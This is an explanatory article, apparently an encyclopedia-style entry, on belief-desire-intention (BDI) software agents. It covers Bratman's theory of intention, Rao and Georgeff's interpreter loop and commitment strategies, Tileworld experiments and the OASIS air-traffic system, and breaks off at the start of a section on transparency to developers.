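# Belief-desire-intention models of agent design and their transparency to developers

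## What are beliefs, desires and intentions in a software agent?

The belief-desire-intention (BDI) model is a way of building software agents from parts named after everyday mental states. An agent is a program that senses an environment and chooses its own actions in pursuit of goals, such as a program that monitors radar data and decides in what order aircraft should land. A BDI agent has separate components for beliefs, desires and intentions. Its beliefs are its information about the world, which may be false. Its desires are the states of affairs it is disposed to bring about, and its intentions are the courses of action it has committed to. Engineers have used BDI agents since the 1980s, for instance in air traffic management and in simulations of air combat.

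Part of the model's appeal is what it offers developers, here meaning anyone who writes, tests, repairs or extends an agent's program, including people who inherited it from someone else. Developers usually want to know why the agent did something and what it will do next, without following every step of execution. People already answer such questions about each other in terms of beliefs and desires. For example, Anna took an umbrella because she believed it would rain and wanted to stay dry. If developers could get true explanations of this kind for a program, they could reason about even a large one in ordinary terms. How often such explanations are true, and how much of the agent's behaviour they cover, is harder to establish, and requires more than labelling parts of the program "beliefs" or "desires".

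### Why intention is a state of its own

The umbrella explanation needs only a desire and a belief. The philosopher Donald Davidson gave this kind of explanation its classic form in 1963. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), he held that a person acts intentionally because they favour actions of some kind and believe that this action is of that kind. Mentioning the intention behind an act then only redescribes the act in light of that reason. Davidson later saw that this account doesn't fit intentions about the future. Someone may intend to write a book review before opening the book, and that intention seems real even though there is no act yet to redescribe.

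Michael Bratman, a philosopher at Stanford, argues in *Two Faces of Intention* (1984) that people are planning creatures who often settle in advance on plans for the future. Sometimes this means picking one of several options that are equally attractive given everything they want and believe. The plan then guides what they do later, which their desires and beliefs alone could not have done. Intentions also have to be consistent with one another in a way that desires do not. Bratman can rationally want to play basketball today and want to finish his paper today, even knowing that he can't do both, but it would be irrational for him to intend both.

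*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, by Bratman, Israel and Pollack, shows what an intention does through the example of an agent who plans to attend a meeting at a certain hour. The plan gives her a definite problem to reason about, which is how to get there on time. It rules out whatever would make her miss the meeting, so she need not spend time weighing those options. It also lets her assume that she will be there and arrange other things around that. Merely wanting to attend would not reliably do any of this, since she might equally want to be somewhere else.

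Plans of this sort are usually incomplete. The agent can decide to buy a book at the bookshop without deciding which route to take or which credit card to use. These gaps affect which plans conflict. A plan to spend all her cash at lunch conflicts with a plan to pay cash for the book, but not with a plan that leaves the payment method open, because she could pay by card.

Plans must also be fairly stable. If an agent reconsidered each plan whenever anything changed, its plans would no longer limit what it has to think about. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman stresses the cases in which people leave an intention alone out of habit, without deliberating about it. Such habits matter for any agent with little time to think, because deliberating about whether to deliberate would save it very little time.

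Some philosophers deny that intentions are a distinct mental state. Sinhababu's *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything* defends the older view that intentions are pairs of desires and beliefs, against the objection that such pairs can't explain how intentions control conduct, resist change and feed into further reasoning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers who follow Elizabeth Anscombe hold that to intend something is already to be on the way to doing it, with no separate mental state involved. Bratman calls his 1984 argument for a distinct state indirect. He sketches a theory in which intentions are a distinct state and counts its plausibility against the desire-belief view.

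The dispute over what human intentions ultimately consist of is less pressing for software developers than it looks. Whoever is right, an agent with limited time needs something that serves the same function as the meeting plan, and a programmer can make it a separate data structure.

### Why programmers wanted a third state

*BDI Agents*, a 1995 paper by Rao and Georgeff of the Australian Artificial Intelligence Institute, uses airport arrivals to explain why a system that acts in a changing world needs beliefs and desires. A system that manages arrivals has to estimate when each aircraft will land, order the landings and issue instructions to pilots while the wind shifts. Its wind readings come from only some aircraft, at some times and places, so no single reading covers all the conditions. It therefore needs beliefs, a store of its best current picture of the world that it updates after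 each reading. It also needs desires, which are information about its objectives and how much each one matters. Desires may conflict if, for example, the system can't land one aircraft at 19:00 and another at 19:01 and also get the most out of the runway.

With beliefs and desires alone, the system could in principle calculate the best action at any moment. But the world changes while the system calculates and while it carries out the result. Decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice, requires a new calculation each time, which takes time the system could have spent acting, and the new answer may be out of date when it arrives. A conventional program, by contrast, runs to the end without checking whether its task still makes sense, so it could go on issuing instructions for a landing order that the wind has already made impossible.

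Rao and Georgeff escape the dilemma by having the system store the course of action it last chose and reconsider it only when something significant has changed. The stored choice is the intention. (When exactly to keep or drop it is a further design decision, the agent's commitment strategy.)

This saves time only if noticing a significant change takes much less time than deciding afresh. Rao and Georgeff assume that the system can notice such changes instantly. Bratman and colleagues face the same issue with their design's filter, which discards options incompatible with the agent's existing plans. The filter has to be fast compared with deliberation, and they are willing to consider fast filters that sometimes let through options they should block and block options that were fine. So even in theory, an agent with intentions gives up some good choices in exchange for speed. A developer who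 expects it always to do the best thing given its beliefs and desires will sometimes predict wrongly.

Rao and Georgeff claim that beliefs, desires and intentions are necessary for this kind of work, but not that they are sufficient. They report that decision theorists questioned whether an agent needs all three, while sociologists and researchers who study groups of agents questioned whether three are enough.

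### Ascribed and built-in mental states

The beliefs, desires and intentions described so far are things that a programmer puts into a program. People also use these words about machines that nobody built that way. Mental states are *built-in* when the program has a component for each, and *ascribed* when an observer uses them to describe a system, whatever it has inside.

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy used a thermostat to argue for ascribing beliefs and goals to machines. The thermostat turns the heat off when the room is a degree above the set temperature and on when it is a degree below. McCarthy gives it exactly three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribes no other beliefs to it, not even about whether the heat is on. Its mechanism may be just a strip of metal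 that bends as it warms. McCarthy concedes that nobody needs beliefs to understand a thermostat. He chose it partly to provoke, and partly because such a simple example makes clear what ascription involves. The description does have one small advantage, since it also applies to thermostats that measure temperature in quite different ways.

According to McCarthy, ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. His most convincing examples involve repair. When the upstairs of his house got too hot, he could ask whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed that it was cold there, or whether the furnace thermostat wrongly believed that the water was cold. Neither thermostat was at fault. A stuck valve had kept a controller from shutting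 off the hot water.

McCarthy makes a similar point about software. Even someone with the complete program listing usually can't observe the program's state at a given moment, and a full simulation may be far too slow. A description in terms of beliefs and goals is also likely to be close to what the designer had in mind, so someone debugging the program can start by looking for a false belief and then read only enough code to find how it arose. McCarthy says people can often do this, but he gives no measurements.

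The philosopher Daniel Dennett turned the same practice into a general account of belief. In *True Believers* (1981), he describes several ways to predict what a thing will do. An observer who takes the *physical stance* works from the thing's physical makeup and the laws of physics. One who takes the *design stance* ignores the physics and assumes that the thing will work as designed, which is how most people predict when an alarm clock will ring. One who takes the *intentional stance* treats the thing as rational, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. For example, the observer might predict that a chess computer will not take a knight because it knows that it would then lose a rook. Dennett then claims that anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the fullest sense.

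That view does not require the system to have any particular internal mechanism. In *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, jbkjr (2021) quotes a later passage of the essay in which Dennett separates two claims that people tend to conflate. The first is that talk of beliefs and desires picks out a real pattern in behaviour. The second is that a matching pattern inside the system produces the behaviour. A person can accept the first claim while doubting the second.

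Allen Newell, another computer scientist, reached a similar position from the engineering side. Engineers describe a computer at several levels, from circuits up to programs, and Newell proposed adding one above these, the *knowledge level*. A description at this level mentions only what the system knows, what its goals are and what actions it can take. One law connects the three. If the system knows that an action will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action. Knowledge here means whatever an observer must attribute to the system to predict its behaviour from this law, and it need not correspond to any particular structure in memory.

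Newell acknowledged that such a description leaves a lot out. When an agent's goals conflict, an observer may know everything the agent knows and still be unable to say which goal it will pursue. McCarthy noted that a programmer can ignore the circuits because the program determines what the computer will do, whereas beliefs and goals never fully determine behaviour. In his *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), he adds that such concepts have meaning only within approximate theories.

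In a comment on jbkjr's post, the AI researcher Rohin Shah observes that success in predicting a system under familiar conditions does not explain why the predictions should hold under unfamiliar ones. He was discussing arguments about AI risk, but the point applies to any developer about to put an agent in a new situation. Such a developer needs further grounds to justify the prediction, such as knowledge of the agent's mechanism.

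### What a built-in belief looks like

A BDI program supplies some of that mechanism. Here is a fragment for a heating agent that can also shut a window, in a notation simplified from languages of this family:

```
+!warm(room)   : window(shut)    <-  switch_on(boiler)
+!warm(room)   : window(open)    <-  !shut(window); switch_on(boiler)
+!shut(window) : motor(working)  <-  run(window_motor)
```

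Each line is a plan that the developer wrote in advance, and together they form the agent's plan library. The part before the colon is the event that makes the plan relevant, in this case the arrival of a goal, which the exclamation mark indicates. The part between the colon and the arrow is the context condition, a test on the agent's current beliefs. The plan's steps follow the arrow.

Suppose the agent receives the goal of warming the room while its belief store contains `window(open)` and `motor(working)`. Only the second plan passes its test. That plan begins by setting another goal, shutting the window, which triggers the third plan. The intention is the stack of two unfinished plans now in the program's memory, with the motor plan on top and the boiler plan underneath. A developer who wonders why the motor is running can look at the stack and see that the agent is shutting the window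 to warm the room.

An observer could also say that the thermostat believes the room is cold and wants it warmer, and this description might predict both devices equally well. But in the heating agent, parts of the description correspond to entries that the developer can print and edit, and that affect what the agent does. The thermostat has no such entries. If the developer deletes `motor(working)`, the third plan fails its test and the agent has no way left to shut the window. In Dennett's terms, the BDI developer has tried to build the agent so that the inner pattern matches the outer one. The match isn't guaranteed, because the developer also chooses the labels, and a label can mislead.

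McCarthy saw that the beliefs ascribed to a program could differ from the sentences it stores. For a program that reasons from explicitly stored sentences, he hoped that a good definition of ascribed belief would pick out those same sentences. He admitted that it would be somewhat embarrassing if an entirely different set of beliefs fitted the program's behaviour just as well.

Built-in states are also much simpler than the human states they are named after. De Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan write in *BDI Agent Architectures* that most agent languages store beliefs as a list of simple positive facts, and that in many of these languages the agent treats anything it can't find in the list or derive from it as false. The heating agent would then have no way to represent uncertainty about the motor.

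The meaning of "goal" varies between agent languages. In some, a goal is a state to reach, and the agent drops it once it believes the state holds. In others, a goal is a task to perform, and a change of belief alone doesn't make the agent drop it. If a person shuts the window by hand just after the heating agent has adopted `!shut(window)`, an agent that treats the goal as a task may still run the motor. A developer needs to know which meaning applies to predict what the agent will do.

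### Why build the components in?

Beliefs, desires and intentions can be ascribed to an agent that has no special components for them, so a designer needs a reason to include such components. Rao and Georgeff state that a team could specify a system in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions and then implement it without an identifiable data structure for any of them. They preferred to have the structures because they are useful when the system must communicate with humans or other agents, and because they "can be expected to simplify" building, maintaining and verifying applications.

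Rao and Georgeff support this expectation with examples from their own projects. The most concrete is an air-combat simulation whose developers had modelled pilots' reasoning with rules in FORTRAN, an older programming language. After they replaced the rules with plans, the time needed to change a tactic fell from two months to less than a day. Rao and Georgeff also report that users could add plans for special situations without modifying the existing ones.

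A drop from two months to a day is hard to dismiss, but it comes from a before-and-after comparison on one system. The switch also brought a new high-level language and a modular plan library along with the mental vocabulary. A library of small, independent rules without mental terms might have produced much of the gain. The figure also measures how quickly people could change the agents, not how well they could predict or explain them.

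### From Bratman to Jason

Histories usually start with Bratman's (1987) book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, which develops his papers from earlier in the decade into a planning theory of intention. The software developed alongside the philosophy. Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky published work on the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS) in 1986 and 1987. It was among the first working BDI systems, and it held plans with triggering conditions and kept its intentions as stacks of unfinished plans. The 1988 architecture of Bratman and colleagues, which had a filter and a separate deliberation process, stayed closer to the theory, but Rao and Georgeff judged it too abstract for a practical system. They worked with PRS and its successor dMARS, whose applications included fault diagnosis for the space shuttle and the management of telecommunications networks. An air traffic system called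 OASIS ran up to seventy or eighty agents at once in trials at Sydney airport.

In 1996 Rao reduced the working core of these systems to a small formal language, AgentSpeak(L), whose plans have the trigger, condition and steps form shown above. Jason, which Rafael Bordini and colleagues described in a 2007 book, is an interpreter for an extended version of that language. De Silva and colleagues find that the basic components have stayed largely the same, though later languages differ in the details. Some of Jason's additions affect what a developer can learn by inspecting an agent. Jason lets an agent explicitly believe that something is false, rather than merely lack the belief that it is true, and can attach to each belief a note of where it came from and when.

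## How does a BDI agent decide what to do?

Most of the time, a BDI agent carries out its existing intentions rather than recalculating at every moment which action would best serve its desires. Its design determines what can interrupt it. Fully explaining what the agent does therefore requires knowing how it turns beliefs and goals into action, as well as what those beliefs and goals are.

### The 1988 architecture

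The architecture that Bratman and colleagues published in 1988 has four processes. They work on the agent's beliefs, its desires, the plans it has adopted, and a library of recipes it could adopt.

The *means-end reasoner* takes each unfinished plan and proposes ways to complete it. If the agent intends to read a certain book today, the reasoner might propose borrowing it from the library or buying it at the bookshop. It can run at any time, but it must run when the plan would otherwise fail for lack of a next step. The *opportunity analyser* responds to changes in the world by proposing options that serve no existing plan, either to satisfy a desire or to avoid a threat.

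The *compatibility filter* then checks each proposed option against the plans the agent already has. Options that fit go on to *deliberation*, which weighs them against one another and turns the chosen one into an intention. Options that clash with a plan normally go no further. To limit the computation the filter needs, Bratman and colleagues suggest having it check only for conflicts that a program can detect quickly, such as two activities that overlap in time or place.

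An agent with only this filter could never abandon a plan for something better, so a *filter override* runs alongside the filter. The designer sets the override's conditions, and when a clashing option meets one of them, the agent deliberates about it. The agent compares the option with the intention it would displace, and may well keep the intention.

Bratman and colleagues illustrate the possible outcomes with Rosie, an imaginary robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie has to fix a faulty display. Rosie assumes that the picture tube has burnt out, plans to replace it, and brings a new tube. When Rosie arrives, it finds something that suggests a different repair. The table shows what can happen, depending on what Rosie finds and whether the override responds.

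| What Rosie finds | Does Rosie reconsider? | What deliberation favours | Is deliberation worth its cost? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The contrast control is off | Yes | Turning it up | Yes |
| The old tube is repairable | Yes | Repairing it, by a small margin | No |
| The old tube is repairable but near the end of its life | Yes | Replacing it, as planned | No |
| A spare tube, worse than the one Rosie brought | No | Keeping to the plan | No |
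| A slightly better spare, and time to compare | No | Using the spare | Yes |
| A slightly better spare, and important work waiting | No | Using the spare | No |

Rosie is *cautious* when it reconsiders and *bold* when it does not. In both cases with a better spare, Rosie installs a tube it would have rejected if it had compared the two. Bratman and colleagues do not count this against the design when important work is waiting, because the better tube would not have justified the time spent comparing. If Rosie had time to compare, however, it has made a real mistake.

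No override can prevent every mistake of this kind. The agent would have to know the result of deliberation in advance to deliberate only when it was worthwhile, and then it could just adopt that result. A designer can only reduce one kind of error by accepting more of another. If tubes are expensive, Rosie should probably reconsider whenever a cheaper repair turns up, even though it will sometimes waste time on an old tube that needs replacing anyway. If one tube is much like another, Rosie should ignore spares and accept an occasional small loss. Bratman and colleagues add in a footnote that an agent might eventually adjust these thresholds itself, such as by raising them when it detects too much fruitless deliberation.

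Rosie's behaviour in the bold cases is hard to explain in terms of beliefs and desires. These may favour the spare tube, so an observer who knew them all would predict that Rosie will use it. But Rosie installs the other tube because of the override conditions, which are not beliefs, desires or intentions.

### The interpreter loop

The 1988 paper names the processes but leaves open how to program most of them. Rao and Georgeff came closer to a program with a loop that the agent repeats for as long as it runs. The comments on the right are additions to their pseudocode:

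```
initialize-state()
repeat
    options  := option-generator(event-queue)   # possible responses
    selected := deliberate(options)             # the ones to adopt
    update-intentions(selected)                 # commit to them
    execute()                                   # act, if an action is due
    get-new-external-events()                   # news from outside
    drop-successful-attitudes()                 # finished business
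    drop-impossible-attitudes()                 # hopeless business
end repeat
```

The call to `initialize-state` sets up the agent's stores. The option generator then reads a queue of events and returns a list of possible responses. Deliberation picks some of these, and `update-intentions` adds them to the agent's existing intentions. If an intention now calls for an atomic action, one the program treats as an indivisible step, `execute` performs it. The agent then adds to the queue any external events that occurred during this pass. Internal events join the queue as they occur. Of the last two calls, the first removes satisfied desires and completed intentions, and the second removes desires and intentions that have become impossible.

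The order of the calls affects behaviour. If the wind changes while an air-traffic agent is deliberating, the agent still performs the action it chose for the old wind, because it checks for external events only after acting. A developer who knows that the sensors registered the change before the agent acted might reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that the agent ignored it.

Taken literally, the loop describes an ideal agent that no one can build. Its beliefs, desires and intentions are each logically closed, so it believes everything that follows from its beliefs, for example. Rao and Georgeff point out that the proof procedures this requires are not computable. A theorem prover may also take an unlimited time to answer a single question, and an agent that has to act before an aircraft lands cannot wait that long. The loop also does not show how to make option generation and deliberation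 fast enough.

Their practical version, a simplified form of PRS and dMARS, keeps the loop but limits what goes into it. The agent explicitly stores only beliefs about the current state of the world, and only as *ground literals*, which are statements that a particular thing has or lacks some property, with no "or" and no "if". The heating agent from the previous section can store `window(open)`, but not the belief that either the window or the door is open.

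The agent uses plans from a library instead of reasoning out most of the means itself, so the option generator only has to find plans whose trigger and precondition match. Each intention becomes a stack of unfinished plans, as in the heating agent, and an agent can have several stacks at once. Some may run in parallel, while others wait for a condition or their turn.

BDI implementations often don't store desires separately. Winikoff and Cranefield (2014), in *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems*, explain that implementations usually treat the arrival of a goal as an event, and the agent responds by choosing a plan. A developer looking for a list of desires may find only a queue of events and some stacks.

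### Which plan, and which intention?

An agent that looks up plans by trigger and precondition often finds more than one candidate. In *Jason*, Bordini and Hübner (2007) describe the steps for AgentSpeak(L), the small language that Rao derived from these systems. In each cycle, the agent first selects one event. The plans whose trigger matches that event are *relevant*, and the relevant plans whose context condition follows from the agent's beliefs are *applicable*. The agent selects one applicable plan, which starts a new stack if the event came from outside, or goes on top of an existing plan's stack if the event was a subgoal of that plan. Finally, the agent selects one stack and runs a single step of it.

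In one example, an agent learns of a concert by an artist it likes. This new belief triggers a plan with the subgoal of booking tickets. If the phone is not busy, a second plan applies, and the agent calls the venue. Between calling and choosing seats, it may run steps of an unrelated intention.

In each cycle, the agent selects an event, a plan and an intention. AgentSpeak(L) does not define the rules for making these selections, and Jason lets developers write their own in Java. Two agents with the same beliefs, goals and plan library can therefore behave differently because their selection rules differ, and inspecting those components will not reveal the difference.

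According to Ingrand and Georgeff's *Managing Deliberation and Reasoning in Real-Time AI Systems* (1990), PRS by default picks at random among the applicable plans when it has no information about which is best. In that case, someone reading the agent's plan library can identify the plans it might use but can't predict which one it will choose.

Developers can supply the missing information through *metalevel plans*, which look like other plans but operate on the agent's own beliefs, goals and intentions. One might trigger when several plans are applicable and rank them by how likely each is to succeed. Another might reorder the agent's intentions. Because PRS runs metalevel plans in the same way as any others, new information from outside can interrupt long deliberation. Ingrand and Georgeff warn that this guarantees only that the agent will notice an event in time. Whether it responds in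 time depends on how the developer has written the metalevel plans.

Metalevel plans also make an agent's choices easier to explain, because developers can inspect a metalevel plan's trigger and steps like those of any other plan in the library. Someone who reads only the plans would miss a selection rule written into the interpreter's code.

### The logic behind the loop

Rao and Georgeff wanted a formal theory of their agents as well as a program. Their theory uses *possible worlds*, each of which represents one way the environment might turn out. Each world is a tree, with a branch for each course of action open to the agent.

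They illustrate it with an agent that guides one aircraft to an airport. The agent is unsure about the wind, so it has a belief world for each possible wind speed at a given point on the route. The branches in each world are the routes, speeds and altitudes the aircraft could fly. Removing every branch on which the aircraft arrives at the wrong time gives the desire worlds. Keeping only the best of the remaining branches, judged by fuel consumption and similar criteria, gives the intention worlds.

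In the simplest version, the agent either believes something or doesn't, with no degrees of belief. Its beliefs, desires and intentions must each be consistent, and it has correct beliefs about what it believes. Rao and Georgeff's informal account is less strict because it allows incompatible desires.

The logic allows beliefs, desires and intentions to relate in different ways. Under a condition called strong realism, an agent desires to achieve only what it believes to be an option. Weak realism rules out only desires for things the agent believes will inevitably not happen. Rao and Georgeff count twelve possible systems and do not think any one of them is correct for every agent.

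If designers can describe how the environment changes and what behaviour they require, they can in principle use the logic to specify an agent and prove that it will show that behaviour and no other. Rao and Georgeff had already verified some behaviours of this kind using model checking, which systematically explores the states of a model.

But such a proof applies to the agent in the model. If that agent believes that the window is open, and that if the window is open the room is cold, it must also believe that the room is cold. The running program may not draw that conclusion, because its belief store can't hold the "if" statement. Rao and Georgeff explain informally how their simplified structures correspond to the theory. For instance, they treat the intention stacks as an efficient way to generate the paths in the intention worlds. A developer would still need to check that the program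 satisfies a theorem's assumptions before relying on it.

### When to drop an intention

Rao and Georgeff define three commitment strategies, which differ in what makes an agent give up an intention. This part of the theory carries over fairly directly to working agents.

- A *blindly committed* agent holds on to its intentions by rejecting any new belief or desire that counts against them.
- A *single-minded* agent lets its beliefs change, and gives up an intention when the new beliefs rule it out.
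- An *open-minded* agent will also give up an intention because its desires have changed.

Suppose the heating agent intends to shut the window to warm the room, and the window motor breaks. A blindly committed agent rejects the evidence that the motor is broken and keeps running it. Single-minded and open-minded agents drop the intention. Suppose instead that the motor works, but the owner goes out and the agent no longer desires a warm room. The single-minded agent still shuts the window, while the open-minded one stops.

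An observer who doesn't know the single-minded agent's strategy could easily misread its behavior. The agent is shutting a window to warm a room it no longer wants warm, so the usual explanation in terms of current desires is false. It formed the intention because of a past desire and still has it because of a rule for keeping intentions. Rao and Georgeff recommend none of the three strategies for general use and leave the choice to each application's developers.

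Ingrand and Georgeff report that PRS, by default, also keeps to the way it has chosen to achieve a goal unless that way fails, even if the environment changes and a better one becomes available. Metalevel plans can change this default. An agent that runs them often will be cautious in the way Rosie was, and one that rarely runs them will be bold.

### How often to reconsider

Much of the experimental work on caution and boldness has used Tileworld, a grid on which an agent scores points by pushing tiles into holes. New holes keep appearing, so the agent has to choose between the hole it is heading for and newer ones. Martha Pollack, one of the designers of the 1988 architecture, created Tileworld with Marc Ringuette.

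Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simplified version of Tileworld to compare agents that differed in how often they reconsidered. The cautious agent deliberated at every time step, and the bold agent only after it had finished with its current hole. Other agents fell in between, deliberating after a fixed number of steps. When the world changed slowly, the bold agents did better because they spent no time reconsidering. When it changed very fast, the cautious agents did best.

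No fixed rate of reconsideration suits every environment. An agent tuned in a calm test environment may reconsider its intentions far too rarely in a busier one, even though its program hasn't changed. A developer can predict exactly when an agent on a fixed schedule will next deliberate, but the schedule doesn't adjust to what happens in the meantime.

Pollack and Ringuette's own agent did take account of it, using a version of the filter override. Fabrizio Cariani, a philosopher, reviews their rule in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*. The agent reopens deliberation if a new hole is worth more than the current one by some margin *v*. Deliberation itself can then use a fuller measure, the likely value of a hole:

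likely value = score ÷ (distance from agent to hole + 2 × total distance from hole to the tiles needed)

The two can disagree, as in a made-up example where *v* is 1 and every hole needs one tile. The agent is heading for a hole worth 10 points that is 4 steps away, with a tile 3 steps from the hole. The hole's likely value is 10 ÷ (4 + 6), or 1. Then a hole worth 12 points appears 10 steps away, with its nearest tile 7 steps from it. The difference in score is 2, which is more than *v*, so the agent deliberates. It finds that the new hole's likely value is only 12 ÷ (10 + 14), or 0.5, so it keeps heading for the first hole and the time spent deliberating is wasted.

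Next, a hole worth 9 points appears one step away, with a tile right beside it. Its likely value is 9 ÷ (1 + 2) = 3, three times that of the current hole. But it scores fewer points than the current hole, so the override does not trigger and the agent walks past.

Cariani objects that a rule about points applies only to Tileworld. A more general rule, to reconsider whenever a new option is sufficiently more desirable overall, would take about as much computation as the deliberation it is meant to avoid, because deliberation is the process of working out overall desirability. If the check always predicted the outcome of deliberation, deliberation would be redundant.

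Other researchers treat reconsideration as reasoning about reasoning, in which the agent estimates whether deliberation is worthwhile. In one model by Martijn Schut and colleagues, the agent divides its average distance from locations on the board by the number of new holes that have appeared since it last deliberated. It reconsiders if the result is no greater than its distance from the hole it is heading for. Cariani doubts that these quantities are good estimates of the value of anything, and sees no reason to describe such a simple test of the surroundings as reasoning about reasoning.

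Cariani proposes that the agent compare options on single factors that it already knows or can estimate with almost no computation, such as points and distance in Tileworld. Each factor has its own threshold, and the agent deliberates again if an option beats its current intention by more than the threshold on any one factor. With a distance threshold of 2 steps, the agent in the example would no longer walk past the 9-point hole, which is 3 steps nearer than its current target. The agent compares an option only with its existing answer to the same question, such as which hole to fill next. If it has no answer yet, it settles the question by ordinary deliberation when the question comes up.

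The proposal would suit developers, because every reconsideration would have a short and true explanation, such as "the new hole was 3 steps nearer". But an option that is slightly better on every factor may be much better overall and still pass no threshold. Cariani handles difficult cases by describing the agent's factors more richly. In a version of the task where the agent needs a certain total of points, for example, reaching that total can be a factor of its own. However, each addition makes the check require more computation and brings it closer to deliberation. Cariani calls for simulations but reports none, so it is an open question whether agents built this way would outperform the older ones.

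### One journey home

Even a stubborn agent has to do something when its plan fails. Winikoff and Cranefield illustrate this with an agent that has three plans for getting home. In the notation of the heating agent, they look like this:

```
+!go_home : train(imminent)              <-  walk(station); check(train_on_time);

catch(train); walk(home)
+!go_home : not raining & have(bicycle)  <-  cycle(home)
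+!go_home : true                         <-  walk(bus_stop); check(buses_running);

catch(bus); walk(home)
```

The context condition of the bus plan is simply "true", so that plan is always applicable. When a plan fails, the agent looks for another one for the same goal, leaving out those it has tried. Here is one run, on a wet day with a train due:

| Moment | What the agent believes | Applicable plans not yet tried | What the agent does |
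| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The goal arrives | Train imminent, raining, has a bicycle | Train, bus | Chooses the train and walks to the station |
| The train turns out to be late | Raining, has a bicycle | Bus | Drops the train plan and walks to the bus stop |
| The buses turn out to be on strike | Not raining, has a bicycle | Bicycle | Drops the bus plan and cycles home |

The agent could just as well have chosen the bus at the start. The plans don't specify that trains are better, so the choice depends on the selection rule.

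The agent gets home by bicycle only because it checks the context conditions again after each failure. Winikoff and Cranefield note that an agent may instead keep the set of plans that were applicable at the start, which here were the train and the bus. With the same beliefs, plans and weather, such an agent would have run out of options at the bus stop and given up.

An agent's giving up can also look strange to an observer. If the rain had continued, no untried plan would have applied and the goal would have failed. This would have happened even if the trains had started running on time while the agent stood at the bus stop, because it had already tried the train plan. If someone then gave the agent the same goal again, it would no longer treat the train plan as tried and could walk back to the station.

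The failed plans also have effects that retrying does not undo. By the end, the agent has walked to the station and then to the bus stop. The bicycle plan's condition checks only whether the agent has a bicycle, so it is true even if the bicycle is still outside the office, and the plan may then fail. Whoever wrote the plan probably assumed the agent would be setting out from work and did not consider that two other plans might already have failed. A developer can still trace such cases by hand with three short plans, but in larger programs retries multiply the possible runs very quickly.

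Other languages handle failure differently. In Jason, a failed plan produces a failure event, and the developer can write a plan that responds to it. In 3APL and 2APL, developers can write repair rules that turn a failed plan into a different one.

Persistence can also come from an agent's plans. Bordini and Hübner's manual includes a robot that collects rubbish on Mars with an unreliable gripper. The robot keeps trying to pick up a piece of rubbish because one line in its plan library sets the same goal again after each attempt. Once it no longer perceives any rubbish, it uses a second plan for that goal, which does nothing.

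### Landing aircraft in order

OASIS, an air-traffic system that Rao and Georgeff describe as being in trials at Sydney airport, uses the same mechanisms on a larger scale. It advised the Flow Director, the controller who decides the order in which aircraft land and tells pilots how to keep to their times. In good weather, up to sixty aircraft could land there in an hour.

*The OASIS Air Traffic Management System* (Ljungberg and Lucas, 1992) describes five global agents, including a sequencer that orders the landings and an agent that models the wind. Each arriving aircraft also has its own agent, so the total could reach seventy or eighty.

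In one example, three aircraft called S1, N and S2 would land at 01:01, 01:02 and 01:03 without intervention, but the runway needs three minutes between landings. The sequencer compares two schedules. The first keeps S1 at 01:01 and delays N by two minutes and S2 by four. The second brings S1 forward to 01:00, delays N by one minute to 01:03 and delays S2 by three minutes to 01:06. The sequencer chooses the second because its total delay is four minutes instead of six, then sends each aircraft's agent its landing time.

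The agent for N now has a means-end problem: how to lose one minute. It rules out circling, which normally takes at least four minutes, and offers the Flow Director a choice between a path 7.5 nautical miles longer and a descent at 280 knots instead of 300. The Flow Director chooses the slower descent, and the agent adopts it. Here a person makes the selection that PRS would otherwise make at random or by a metalevel plan, so no one could predict the result from a description of the agent alone.

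N then passes a radio beacon one minute late. Its agent has a plan, triggered when the aircraft reaches a checkpoint, that subtracts the expected time from the actual one and calls for a new flight plan only if the difference exceeds a stored limit. This acts as a filter override, since a quick subtraction determines whether the agent does any computationally intensive planning. The agent cancels the slower descent, and N still lands at 01:03. The agent has kept its intention to land at that time and changed only the means. If N had been too late to land at 01:03, its agent would have requested a new landing time from the sequencer, which would have had to move S2 as well.

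According to Rao and Georgeff, the sequencer is single-minded. It keeps to its landing order until it believes that all the aircraft have landed in that order, or until it no longer believes that the next aircraft can land on schedule. If the wind changes but every aircraft can still land on schedule, it does not recalculate. It will therefore sometimes keep an order that it would reject if it recalculated, just as Rosie ignored the better spare, but this spares pilots and controllers a stream of revised instructions.

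Some obvious explanations of what OASIS does are false. The sequencer searches for the order with the least delay, but if the search takes too long, the system may interrupt it and use the best order found so far, adding any leftover aircraft at the end on a first-come, first-served basis. The sequencer may therefore have chosen an order because the search ran out of time, not because that order had the least delay. Similarly, an aircraft agent may never propose flying low at full speed, even when that would get the aircraft in on time, because its developers included only the most fuel-efficient trajectories in its plans. It would be wrong to explain this by saying that the agent weighed the option and rejected it.

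With dozens of agents, the reason for one aircraft's behaviour may also be in another aircraft's agent. Each agent's beliefs, goals and intentions are private, and other agents can learn about them only by sending a message. If S2 slows down because N was late, S2's agent has only the belief that the sequencer has given it a new landing time. To find the full reason, a developer has to trace the messages back from S2 to the sequencer and then to N.

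## What can transparency mean when the developer's model is partial?

Developers rarely know everything that affects a BDI agent's behaviour, especially when other agents cause some of that behaviour, as in OASIS. Someone who knows only an agent's beliefs, goals and intentions has a *partial model* of it, a description that leaves out some of the state or mechanism behind its behaviour. Researchers have used "transparent" in several senses, and whether the agent is transparent to that person depends on which sense is meant.

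### Four definitions

*Designing and implementing transparency for real time inspection of autonomous robots* (Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson, 2017) collects the definitions of transparency used in robotics. One comes from the Principles of Robotics of the EPSRC, a British research council. Under the fourth principle, robots must not deceive vulnerable users in order to exploit them, and their "machine nature" should be transparent. This treats transparency as the absence of deception. Theodorou and colleagues object that technical documentation on a website, which users would have to find, read and understand, could satisfy this principle. A robot that is obviously a machine could also still baffle the people who programmed it.

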